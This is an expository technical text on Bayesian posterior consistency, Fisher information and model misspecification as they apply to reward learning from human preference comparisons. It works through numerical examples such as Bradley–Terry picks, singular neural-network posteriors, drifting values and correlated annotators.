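Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone who believes a sharp prior should use it and ignore failures that have probability zero under it. But they observe that people usually choose the details of a prior for mathematical convenience, and the priors of most reward learners were surely chosen this way. They also prove a result for people who reject the idea of a true parameter. Under mild conditions, a prior is consistent for every hypothesis exactly when someone with any other prior would be sure that their forecasts would eventually agree with forecasts based on the first prior, in a weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins used.

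*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* explains that putting some prior probability directly on each troublesome case guarantees consistency in those cases, by Doob's theorem, but can destroy it in others. In the drafting example, Q has half the prior probability, so the posterior is certain to concentrate on Q if Q is true, but the same prior probability also draws the posterior toward Q when Q is false.

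Diaconis and Freedman recommend the "what if" method, in which the designer imagines a truth, generates data from it, computes the posterior and checks whether the answer is acceptable. In the location problem, this would reveal the estimate switching between two wrong values. The designer of a reward learner could simulate users with sparse values, extreme values or an unusual pattern of errors before involving real users, but would find only the failures that occur in the cases they thought to simulate.

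### Linear rewards

The theory is well developed for rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Diaconis and Freedman state that in smooth families with finitely many parameters, the posterior is consistent exactly when the truth is in the prior's support. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves a version for Bradley–Terry comparisons in which the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and the noise level is also unknown. The comparisons must be independent, and the feature differences between options must be bounded and vary in every direction. Under any prior with full support on the weights and noise level, the posterior then concentrates on the truth if the model is correct and the true values lie in the parameter space. Fixing the sum and sign of the weights allows the noise level to be learned too.

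The condition about directions fails for an assistant whose short answers never contain jargon. Requiring non-negative weights also assigns probability zero to a user who dislikes one of the features.

An assistant that chooses its next question based on earlier answers does not produce independent comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), which is about ranking students' essays, proves consistency for this case when the number of items is finite. Its conditions hold if the learner sometimes picks a pair at random and otherwise picks the pair that looks most informative. Asking some random questions therefore preserves the guarantee, though a few comparisons will be less useful.

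These results assume that the list of features is complete. If the designer lets the list grow, the prior on the weights matters again. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers numerical responses that depend on an infinite sequence of yes-or-no features. The prior mixes models that use only the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on. The posterior is consistent for every true function if each model has standard normal priors, but it is usually inconsistent if the priors are flat, even though flat priors appear to assume less.

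### Gaussian-process rewards

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of answers have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two answers are related, usually according to how similar the answers are. *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression* (Ghosal and Roy, 2006) proves consistency when the observations are yes-or-no responses and a known S-shaped function turns the unknown function into a probability. The result applies directly if users compare every answer with the same reference answer. The unknown function is then each answer's reward minus the reference's. Comparisons between two varying answers need a further argument, because the reward difference is always zero when the two answers are identical, and the theorem excludes kernels that are degenerate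 in this way.

The proof shows that the process gives positive probability to functions uniformly close to the truth, then constructs the tests needed for consistency. The features must lie in a bounded region, and the kernel must be smooth, with at least d + 3 derivatives for d features even in the most favourable case. Combinations of the kernel must be able to approximate the true function, which for many kernels can be any continuous function. The prior must also allow every positive value of the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the reward can vary between similar answers. Ghosal and Roy also warn that the conventional gamma prior on the scale of the process puts too much probability near zero to meet their conditions.

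Convergence here means that the average error shrinks to zero, with each kind of answer weighted by how often it appears. If users never see an answer longer than 1,000 words, the theorem does not guarantee convergence for longer ones. For users who give numerical ratings instead of choices, *A Nonparametric Bayesian Methodology for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) credits Choi and Schervish with a consistency proof.

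### Neural-network rewards

The theorems for neural networks are further from practice. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves that the posterior can concentrate at the best possible rate under a wide range of priors on the network's weights, including Gaussian ones. Such a result has to concern the function the network computes, because the weights are not identifiable. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

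The theorem is about the exact posterior over all the weights of a fully connected network. A reward model for a language assistant usually has a different architecture and billions of weights, and developers can only approximate its posterior. Applying the theorem to such a model means assuming that the human model is right and that the approximation preserves the relevant behaviour.

The Laplace method that covers only the last 512 parameters is easier to analyse, because freezing the others makes the reward linear in 512 features. A normal prior on those parameters has full support, so if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, enough varied comparisons would correct any mistake in the parameters. The prior gives every other set of features probability zero, so no number of comparisons could correct a poor choice of features.

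## Estimating how fast uncertainty shrinks and when it stops

Even if evidence can correct a prior, it may take an impractical amount. A designer can estimate that amount from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the evidence depend on the unknown values. Uncertainty about a fixed value vanishes only if the total information about it keeps growing, so the Fisher information also helps show when learning will stall.

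### Fisher information and the shape of the posterior

Let p_θ(x) be the probability that a hypothesis with parameter θ gives to observation x. The Fisher information is the expected square of the slope of the log-likelihood:

I(θ) = E[(d ln p_θ(x) / dθ)²]

When the slope is steep, a small change in θ makes the observations noticeably more or less probable. A rival hypothesis that differs from the truth by a small amount δ loses about I(θ) × δ²/2 nats per observation. Fisher information therefore measures how fast evidence accumulates against nearby hypotheses, just as the KL divergence did for the 70% and 40% hypotheses.

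In a Bradley–Terry comparison with β = 1, the unknown is the difference in reward Δ, and the user picks answer A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The slope of ln p with respect to Δ is 1 − p, and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −p. Averaging the squares over the two possible picks gives

I(Δ) = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

For other values of β, the information is β² × p(1 − p). It is largest when the user is equally likely to pick either answer and falls toward zero as the pick becomes predictable.

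The Bernstein–von Mises theorem converts this number into a rate. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) gives a version for independent observations from a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters. It has four conditions:

- the log-likelihood varies smoothly with the parameters near the true value θ₀;
- the Fisher information at θ₀ is positive in every direction;
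- there are tests that distinguish θ₀ from all parameters more than any given distance away, with error probabilities that go to zero; and
- the prior has a continuous, positive density at θ₀.

After n observations, the posterior is then close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (or another equally efficient one), with variance 1 / (n × I(θ₀)). "Close" means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event goes to zero as n grows. With several parameters, the information is a matrix, and its inverse replaces 1 / I(θ₀).

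Laplace proved the first case in 1774, for an unknown percentage with a flat prior. The earlier user picked the short option 700 times out of 1,000, so the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

Under these conditions, the standard deviation falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much evidence. This is much slower than the exponential fall in the two-hypothesis example, because a continuous range always contains values so close to the true one that the evidence so far can't rule them out. The theorem also implies that a 95% credible interval (one that has 95% posterior probability) will contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. This depends on the model being correct, and the interval can be misleadingly narrow if it isn't.

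### What a comparison is worth

Very one-sided comparisons contain little information about the size of a difference. The table shows how many comparisons of the same two answers would reduce the standard deviation of Δ to 0.1.

| Difference in reward | Share of picks for the better answer | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
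| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

For 100 comparisons, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.23 when the difference is 1, and about 1.2 when the difference is 5, because nearly every pick is then the same. The assistant soon knows which answer is better, which is enough if it only has to choose between those two. It also needs the size of the difference if it has to weigh a small chance of the better answer against some other benefit.

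The normal approximation is unreliable in the second case. There is a 51% chance that all 100 picks favour the better answer. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as Δ increases, and only the prior limits the learner's estimate of the difference. A normal prior with variance 1 carries as much information as about 5 comparisons when the difference is 1, and about 150 when it is 5.

Counting observations is therefore a crude way to judge whether the approximation holds. A simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) suggests that in smooth models it becomes useful at several hundred to several thousand observations. Spokoiny (2013), in *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, shows that the approximation works if the cube of the number of parameters is small compared with the number of observations. Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein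 – von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, give an example in which it fails as the number of parameters approaches the cube root of the number of observations.

The Laplace method, when applied to the last layer of a reward model, covers about 512 parameters. The cube of 512 is about 134 million, and few developers have close to that many comparisons. The bell curve may still be adequate, since the cube condition is sufficient in general and the counterexample covers only one model, but the theorem gives little assurance that it is.

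### Neural networks and singular models

The theorem requires positive Fisher information in every direction, and neural networks don't satisfy this. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) calls a model regular if its parameters are identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is always positive definite, and singular otherwise. Almost all learning machines with layers or hidden variables are singular. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) states that this is true of neural networks of virtually any architecture.

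A network with two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose an assistant represents the value a user places on brevity as a × b, where a is a weight in one layer and b a weight in the next. Each pick compares a brief answer with an otherwise identical long one, so Δ = ab. The information matrix is p(1 − p) times

[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant is zero whatever the weights are. Increasing a and reducing b in proportion changes nothing the user does.

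Now suppose the user doesn't care about brevity and picks each answer half the time. The weights that fit exactly are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two crossing lines, so a bell curve can't approximate the posterior well. If the prior is flat between −1 and 1 for each weight and the picks split evenly, the posterior is approximately proportional to exp(−n × a²b²/8). The probability that a is more than 0.1 from zero is 82% after 100 picks and still 51% after 10,000, but the standard deviation of the product ab falls from 0.15 to 0.018.

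The assistant therefore learns the reward while its weights remain uncertain, which is harmless if it acts only on the reward. But measuring the uncertainty by fitting a bell curve to all the weights requires the inverse of the information matrix, which does not exist here. Developers who use this method have to add something to the matrix to make it invertible, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on what they add. Freezing everything below the last layer avoids the problem, as long as the features reaching that layer vary in every direction.

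Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes the posterior in these cases. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) explains that, after a suitable change of coordinates, the posterior of a singular model approaches a mixture of simple shapes built from expressions like exp(−n × a²b²). Watanabe's theory also replaces half the number of parameters with a quantity called λ in the formula for how quickly forecasts improve. In the two-weight example, λ is 1/2 rather than 1, so the assistant's forecasts improve faster than its number of weights would suggest. *Dead Directions* (2026) notes that these coordinates are hard to find for a network with millions of parameters. A designer using a large reward model may therefore know that the standard rate does not apply but be unable to calculate the right one.

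### When the total information stays finite

The 1/√n rate assumes that each observation is about as informative as the last. If observations become less informative, the agent may stay uncertain no matter how many it sees. Blume and Easley (1993), in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, give the exact condition for two hypotheses that predict a sequence of independent yes-or-no observations, with probabilities that can change over time but stay bounded away from 0 and 1. The posterior converges to the true hypothesis if and only if the KL divergences between the two hypotheses' predictions sum to infinity.

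Suppose an assistant gets better at anticipating what a user wants, so the two drafts it shows become more alike. Let w be the value to the user of cutting 100 words, and suppose that the drafts in question t differ by 100/t words. The information about w in that pick is p(1 − p)/t², which is at most 1/(4t²), and over an infinite series of questions the total is at most 0.41. If the prior for w is normal with variance 1, the expected posterior variance can never be less than 1 / (1 + 0.41), or 0.71. (The bound is the van Trees inequality, a Bayesian relative of the Cramér–Rao bound.)

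If the drafts differ by 100/√t words instead, the total information grows without limit and the uncertainty eventually vanishes. But the information grows only as the logarithm of the number of picks. After a million picks, the bound on the expected variance is still 0.22, a standard deviation of 0.47.

In Blume and Easley's example, an agent that never learns which hypothesis is true can still forecast well, because the two hypotheses' predictions converge. The assistant with nearly identical drafts will also forecast the user's picks well, because they are close to coin tosses. But those forecasts will be little help if it later has to choose between answers that differ by 500 words.

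With several unknown values, the information has to grow in every direction that affects a decision. Jayasinghe and colleagues express this condition for Bradley–Terry comparisons by summing the matrices p(1 − p) × x xᵀ, where x lists the differences between the two options. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum, which is the information in the least-explored direction, has to go to infinity. They obtain the normal shape and the 1/√n rate under a stronger condition, that the average information per comparison converges to a positive limit in every direction. Keeping a positive share of the comparisons for every pair is enough for consistency, but the average may not converge if those shares fluctuate forever.

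Suppose the user from the earlier example, who values brevity by a and plain language by b, makes 10,000 comparisons. In 999 of every 1,000, the choice is between a brief, plain answer and a long one full of jargon. In the other, it is between a brief answer with jargon and a long, plain one. If p(1 − p) is about 0.2, the resulting standard deviation is 0.02 for a + b, 0.7 for a − b, and about 0.35 for a alone. The uncertainty about a is still large because nearly all the information about the difference between a and b comes from the ten comparisons of the second kind. It will eventually vanish with more comparisons in the same proportions, unlike in the version where the second kind never occurred.

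### Situations the evidence does not cover

Similar gaps can occur between situations. Suppose one pick in 10,000 concerns advice about medication. After 10,000 picks, the assistant has a 37% chance of having seen none of these questions, and collecting 100 of them would take about a million picks. If what users want from such advice is unrelated to what they want elsewhere, the total number of picks is almost no guide to how much the assistant knows about what they want here. Its forecasts will still look excellent on average, because these questions hardly affect the average.

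Whether the posterior reflects such a gap depends on the hypothesis space. Suppose the assistant has learned the value of cutting 100 words from answers between 100 and 400 words long, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If its hypotheses are all linear, its standard deviation for the difference between a 200-word and a 3,000-word answer is 28 × 0.02, or 0.56. This calculation relies on the assumption that users dislike the thirtieth hundred words exactly as much as the third. With a typical Gaussian-process prior, the assistant would be about as uncertain about a 3,000-word answer as it was before seeing any evidence. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a small reported uncertainty about an unfamiliar situation may result only from the designer's choice of model.

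Comparisons can also cover every answer but include few that connect one group of answers to another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), building on work by Pukdee and colleagues, relates the amount of data a learner needs to the connectivity and margin of the comparisons. Suppose users compare English answers with English ones and French answers with French ones, and only ten comparisons cross between the languages. However many same-language comparisons there are, the information about the average difference in reward between the languages is at most 10 × 0.25, so the standard deviation of that difference is at least 0.63.

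The margin is the difference in reward between two answers the learner must rank. At a margin of 0.1, the learner needs about 1,600 comparisons before the margin is twice its posterior standard deviation. At a margin of 5, a handful is enough to rank the answers. Ranking two answers therefore takes more comparisons when the margin is small, but estimating the margin to a given precision takes fewer.

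### Rates for preference learning

Recent proofs give guarantees for a finite number of comparisons, rather than only in the limit. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies a learner that always acts on its current estimate of the reward, with no bonus for trying uncertain answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model and N candidate reward functions, which include the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences, summed over all the pairs compared so far, stay below

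2e × ln(N × T / δ)

throughout T rounds. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 104. After 10,000 comparisons the average squared error is thus at most 0.0104, for a typical error of about 0.1. Apart from the logarithm, this is the familiar 1/√n rate. The bound covers only the pairs that the learner compared, so it gives no direct guarantee about other answers.

According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), earlier guarantees for this kind of learning required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the largest possible reward, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The growth arises because, as the table above shows, the information in a comparison shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ) when one answer almost always wins. The paper disproves the conjecture with an algorithm whose data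 requirements avoid the exponential growth.

This growth is avoidable in principle. Measuring a difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.23 by direct comparison would take a learner about 430,000 picks. If the learner can find three intermediate answers spaced 2.5 apart, it can measure four differences of 2.5 and add them up, which takes about 4,500 picks in total for the same precision. Someone still has to find or write those intermediate answers, and an assistant with little information about the user may be unable to identify them.

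The error can shrink faster than 1/√n when choices have no noise. Suppose a user accepts every answer below some length and rejects every longer one, and the assistant tries random lengths up to 1,000 words. The gap between the longest accepted answer and the shortest rejected one averages about 20 words after 100 tries and 2 words after 1,000, so the error falls as 1/n. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply here because the likelihood drops suddenly to zero instead of varying smoothly. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) bounds the error of any estimate that agrees with every recorded preference, but its bound also requires the preferences to be informative in every direction. Real users make mistakes, so designers should not count on this rate.

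### Agents that stop learning

These rates depend on evidence continuing to arrive, but an agent's own actions often determine what it observes, so it may stop learning while still uncertain. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) showed that a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing the demand at each may never learn which price is best, even when following an optimal policy. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, McLennan (1984) showed that this can also happen when the seller chooses from a continuous range of prices.

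Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give a simple example in which the posterior stops changing. At price x, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9x under hypothesis 0 and 0.8 − 0.3x under hypothesis 1. Both probabilities are 0.5 when the price is 1, so a sale at that price is not evidence for either hypothesis. A seller who gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 2/3, and who chooses the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, will set a price of exactly 1 every time, so the posterior stays at 2/3.

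The posterior can also converge to that point from other starting beliefs. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with linear demand, the probability of hypothesis 1 can approach 2/3 but never cross it. If hypothesis 1 is true, a seller who starts at 1/2 will always end at 2/3. If hypothesis 0 is true, their formula gives a 50% chance of ending at 2/3 and a 50% chance of finding the truth. Under the seller's own prior, the chance of never finding out is therefore 75%. The best price is 0.78 under hypothesis 0 and 1.33 under hypothesis 1, so a seller who never finds out loses a little on every customer forever. In simulations, the total loss after 500 customers equaled the expected revenue from about 27 ideally priced sales and was still growing steadily.

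A small amount of deliberate experimentation fixes this. The seller lost only about 4 sales over 2,000 customers by charging 0.5 whenever the probability of hypothesis 1 was within 0.3 of the trap. The experimental price has to be informative. When it was 1 instead of 0.5, the loss was 144 sales. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) reports a similar solution for an electricity supplier whose prices settled while its estimates were still wrong. Randomly perturbing the prices made the estimates converge to the true values.

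Whether the agent learns the truth also depends on how much it cares about the future. Blume and Easley summarise a 1988 result by David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer for an agent that discounts later rewards. If information is strictly valuable and the agent is patient enough, it will learn the truth with probability one, because it will accept a short-term loss to get away from an uninformative action. If it is impatient enough and starts at the wrong point, it is optimal never to learn. Incomplete learning can therefore be optimal by the agent's own standards, though it may be a mistake by the user's.

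Blume and Easley call incomplete learning "delicate" because other changes in an agent's circumstances tend to push it away from the uninformative action. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) finds the same for freight prices: a policy that looks one observation ahead can get stuck when every load is alike, but not when the loads vary in suitable ways. This is encouraging for an assistant, since users ask about many different things and one uninformative answer is unlikely to be best for all of them. In RLHF, the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model may also help, because it keeps a language model's answers varied even when the model acts on its current estimate.

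However, an assistant that can decide not to ask has an action that is uninformative in every situation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an online retailer's agent that learns how customers respond to advertisements only when it bids for advertising space. Once it plans to bid nothing, it stops learning, though one positive bid is enough to restart the learning. An assistant that has stopped showing users alternative drafts could restart its learning in much the same way, but only if something in its design makes it do so.

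### When another question costs too much

Even an agent that plans perfectly will stop asking questions while it still has some doubt if each question carries a penalty. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want either of two actions. It can ask the user, whose answers are independent and correct 70% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong action and 0.02 for each question.

Before asking anything, the assistant has a 50% chance of acting wrongly. One question reduces this to 30%, which is well worth 0.02. Now suppose it looks only one question ahead. If the second answer agrees with the first, its doubt will fall to 15.5%, and if the second answer disagrees, its doubt will return to 50%. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.58 and 0.42, so the expected doubt is

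0.58 × 0.155 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The second answer cannot improve the decision, because even if it disagreed with the first, the two actions would be equally good. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will therefore stop asking while it still has 30% doubt.

Asking two more questions would help, because the assistant would change its choice if both answers disagreed with it. The two questions would reduce the expected chance of a wrong action from 30% to about 22%, for a total penalty of 0.04. The best plan is to keep asking until the answers for one hypothesis outnumber those for the other by some margin m. The assistant's doubt is then 1 / (1 + (7/3)^m), and the average number of questions is m × (1 − 2 × doubt) / 0.4.

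| Margin | Doubt when the assistant stops | Average number of questions | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 0.22 |

The assistant should stop at a margin of 3, with about 7% doubt. It will then be wrong about 7% of the time, as its posterior implies. If the decision applied to 100 similar actions, so that a mistake carried a loss of 100 instead of 1, the best margin would be 9 and the remaining doubt about 0.05%. Patience has the same effect, because the more often an agent will use an answer, the more certain it should be before it stops asking. A designer who expects the assistant to become practically certain is therefore assuming that the loss from asking questions is very small compared with the loss from the mistakes they prevent.

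### Values that change

So far we have assumed that the user's values stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, says that people's preferences constantly drift. If so, old evidence gradually goes out of date, and uncertainty levels off even if the agent keeps observing.

Suppose a value changes at each step by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and the agent then observes it with noise of variance 1. If all the distributions are normal and the agent's variance is v after one observation, it is v + 0.01 before the next. Adding the information from that observation gives the new variance v′:

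1/v′ = 1/(v + 0.01) + 1

The variance stops falling when v′ = v, which requires v² + 0.01v − 0.01 = 0, so v is about 0.095 and the standard deviation settles at about 0.31. If the value were fixed, the standard deviation would reach 0.1 after 100 observations and keep falling. If the agent instead sees one Bradley–Terry pick per step, the variance settles higher, at about 0.2. This follows from the same calculation with a noise variance of 4, because a pick carries at most 0.25 units of information about a reward difference.

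The agent's estimate also lags behind the value. In this example, each observation moves the estimate about 9.5% of the way from what the agent expected to what it saw. If the value starts to rise steadily, the estimate will trail it by almost ten steps. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns which aspects of product reviews a user cares about, showed such a lag when a simulated user's preference shifted from one aspect to another.

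If an agent assumes fixed values, its posterior does not reflect any of this. After 1,000 steps of the same drift, the posterior standard deviation is 0.03, but the agent's typical error is about 1.8 because it weights old and new observations equally.

Real values may not drift forever. *PEARL* (2026), which concerns learners that have to forget outdated preferences, calls endless drift at a constant rate unrealistic and says people change quickly for a while and then settle. In its simulations, preferences changed over the first three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. A learner that explored during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of one that did not. The experimenters built the settling into the simulation, so the result shows how to handle such users but not how common they are. If values do settle, an agent that can also learn the rate of drift could eventually become certain.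 An agent that assumes a constant rate would stay uncertain because it would keep discounting its old observations.

If an agent models the drift, its variance also rises by 0.01 per step after it stops asking questions, so an agent that stopped at 0.1 is back at 1 after 90 steps. If it also weighs its current uncertainty against the burden of asking, it will at some point start asking again. An agent that assumes values are fixed will keep the variance it had when it stopped.

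## Working out where the posterior goes when no hypothesis is true

If an agent assumes that a user's values are fixed when they actually drift, none of its hypotheses is true. Its posterior still narrows, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. A designer can work out where the posterior will end up by repeating the earlier argument about KL divergence without assuming that any hypothesis is true.

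### Berk's theorem

Take the assistant whose only hypotheses are that the user picks the short answer 70% or 40% of the time, and suppose the real share is 60%. Each pick moves the log odds by the same amount as before, but the average change in favour of the 70% hypothesis is now

0.6 × 0.5596 − 0.4 × 0.6931 = 0.0585 nats.

This is also the difference between two KL divergences. The divergence from the true 60% is 0.0811 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.0226 for the 70% hypothesis. In general, for a truth P₀ and two hypotheses P₁ and P₂,

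E₀[ln(P₁(x) / P₂(x))] = KL(P₀, P₂) − KL(P₀, P₁)

because the terms in ln P₀(x) cancel. By the law of large numbers, the log odds after n independent observations are roughly n times this difference, so every hypothesis that is further from the truth than the closest one loses its probability exponentially. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give this derivation for two hypotheses, and it extends to any finite list.

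Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk called this set the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to infinite-dimensional spaces, with conditions on the size of the space and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses.

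The assistant's log odds do not drift when the user's real share is 55.3%. If the share is higher, the assistant will eventually become certain of the 70% hypothesis, whether the real share is 56% or 95%. More picks increase its certainty but do not reduce its error. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, likewise notes that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate in models with finitely many parameters, but that more data generally cannot fix a wrong likelihood.

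Concentration also takes longer when every hypothesis is wrong, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. If the user's real share is 60%, 50 picks have a 23% chance of favouring the 40% hypothesis, compared with about 1% if the share is 70%.

### Close predictions and wrong values

By Berk's theorem, the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses that forecast best, as measured by the logarithm of the probability they give to what happened. A reward learner needs a hypothesis that leads to good decisions, and the ones that forecast best may not do so.

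KL divergence weights each kind of question by how often it comes up, regardless of the stakes. Suppose 999 picks in every 1,000 concern style, and the user takes the short answer in 60% of them. The remaining pick concerns medication, and the user takes the cautious answer 95% of the time. One hypothesis predicts 62% short picks on style but only 5% cautious picks on medication. The other predicts 55% short picks on style and the correct 95% cautious picks on medication. The first diverges from the truth by 0.0035 nats per pick and the second by 0.0051, so the posterior concentrates on the first, which reverses the user's preference about medication, and will almost certainly have done so by 100,000 picks.

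A learner can predict choices perfectly and still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a user compares many answers with the same reference answer, and 5% of the picks are slips that choose either answer at random. An answer worth 5 more than the reference then wins 96.9% of the time, and one worth 10 more wins 97.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry learner with β = 1 and no allowance for slips can match both rates exactly by inferring differences of 3.4 and 3.7. Given a choice between the first answer for certain and a 60% chance of the second (with the reference otherwise), the learner will take the first, because it calculates expected gains over the reference of 3.4 and 2.2. Under the user's actual rewards, the gains are 5 and 6, so the gamble is better.

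Jewson explains that a few odd observations matter so much because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a hypothesis's probability for an observation approaches zero. Removing an outlier or slightly altering the tails of the model can therefore change the best-fitting hypothesis a great deal. In the example, a difference of 10 would mean a loss to the reference only once in 22,000 picks, but slips produce one every 40 picks.

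For some models and purposes, the closest hypothesis is also the most useful. In a linear regression with normal noise, the closest hypothesis has the smallest squared error of any in the space, even if the noise isn't really normal. In that case, a designer who cares about squared error can rely on Berk's target if the posterior reaches it. No similar general result connects choice probabilities to the quality of an agent's decisions, so researchers have to measure the damage from wrong human models case by case.

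### A tie between wrong hypotheses

When Berk's set contains more than one hypothesis, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a learner watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Both are 0.0204 nats from the truth. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log odds of the 60% hypothesis and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift.

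The standard deviation of a random walk grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of the log odds is 0.405 × 100 = 40.5 nats. The median distance from even odds is about 27 nats, or odds of hundreds of billions to one. The learner has a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, although the two are equally wrong and the evidence favours neither on average.

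The favored hypothesis will also change infinitely often, because a walk of this kind keeps returning to zero with probability one. But the returns become rare, and in any long run of tosses there is about an even chance that the favored hypothesis does not change at all in the second half. Someone who checked the posterior from time to time could easily think it had settled.

This doesn't contradict the martingale theorem, which holds only under the learner's own prior. That prior gives probability zero to the sequences a fair coin produces.

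Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near ties behave similarly for a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, the 60% hypothesis is closer to the truth, but the 40% hypothesis still has a 16% chance of leading after 10,000 tosses. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from molecular data have long obtained implausibly high posterior probabilities, and competition between nearly equally wrong models is one explanation.

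Adding every percentage between 40% and 60% to the hypothesis space would solve the problem for the coin. In reward learning, a similar tie could arise between two simple accounts of a user's motives when the real motives are a mixture of the two. To fix this, the designer would have to think of adding the mixture to the hypothesis space.

### A narrow posterior with the wrong width

If a single hypothesis, θ*, is closest to the truth, the posterior can look as it would if the model were correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that it still approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√n. Their conditions are comparable to those for a correct model, with θ* in place of the truth.

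The curve gathers around θ*, but its width may not match the real uncertainty about θ*. With one parameter, let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, and let J be the average squared slope of the log-likelihood there, taken over the true distribution. The posterior variance is approximately

1 / (nV),

while the variance of the estimate, if someone repeated the whole study many times, is approximately

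J / (nV²).

J and V both equal the Fisher information when the model is correct, so the two formulas agree. If the model is wrong, the formulas can differ by any factor.

Suppose an assistant estimates a user's ideal answer length from requests, as before, but assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 100 words when it is really 200. In units of 100 words, V is 1 and J is 4, so the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be. Its 95% intervals contain the ideal length only 67% of the time, and more requests don't raise that percentage. If the real standard deviation were 50 words, the intervals would be too wide and contain the ideal length more than 99.9% of the time.

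Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions of the theorem for both correct and incorrect models. They replace the usual technical smoothness conditions with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log prior both be concave in the parameters. Bradley–Terry comparisons with linear rewards, a known β and a normal prior meet this requirement, so a common kind of reward learner can have a posterior that is close to a bell curve but has the wrong width when the model is incorrect.

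### A thousand answers from ten annotators

Developers often treat every human judgement as independent, even when a few people supplied most of them. Suppose 10 annotators each make 100 choices between a short answer and a detailed one, and 60% of the choices are for the short answer. If a learner treats these as 1,000 independent observations, its posterior for how often people would choose the short answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

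But annotators have their own tastes, so two choices by the same person tend to agree more than two choices by different people. Suppose the correlation between choices by the same annotator is 0.1. This is what would result if the annotators' individual shares had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so it isn't an extreme figure. With m choices per annotator and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall share is larger than the learner thinks by a factor of

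1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9.

The 1,000 choices therefore carry as much information as about 92 independent ones. The learner's interval is too narrow by a factor of √10.9, or 3.3, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true share only about 45% of the time. The general theorem in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) includes dependent observations, so Bernstein–von Mises results for wrong models can cover this kind of mistake too.

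Asking the same people more questions barely helps. As m grows, the information approaches that of 10/0.1 = 100 independent choices. With a million choices from the ten annotators, the learner's posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, while the real one would still be 4.9. The posterior would have concentrated on the average taste of those ten people. If 1,000 choices came instead from a hundred annotators making ten each, they would provide as much information as 526 independent choices.

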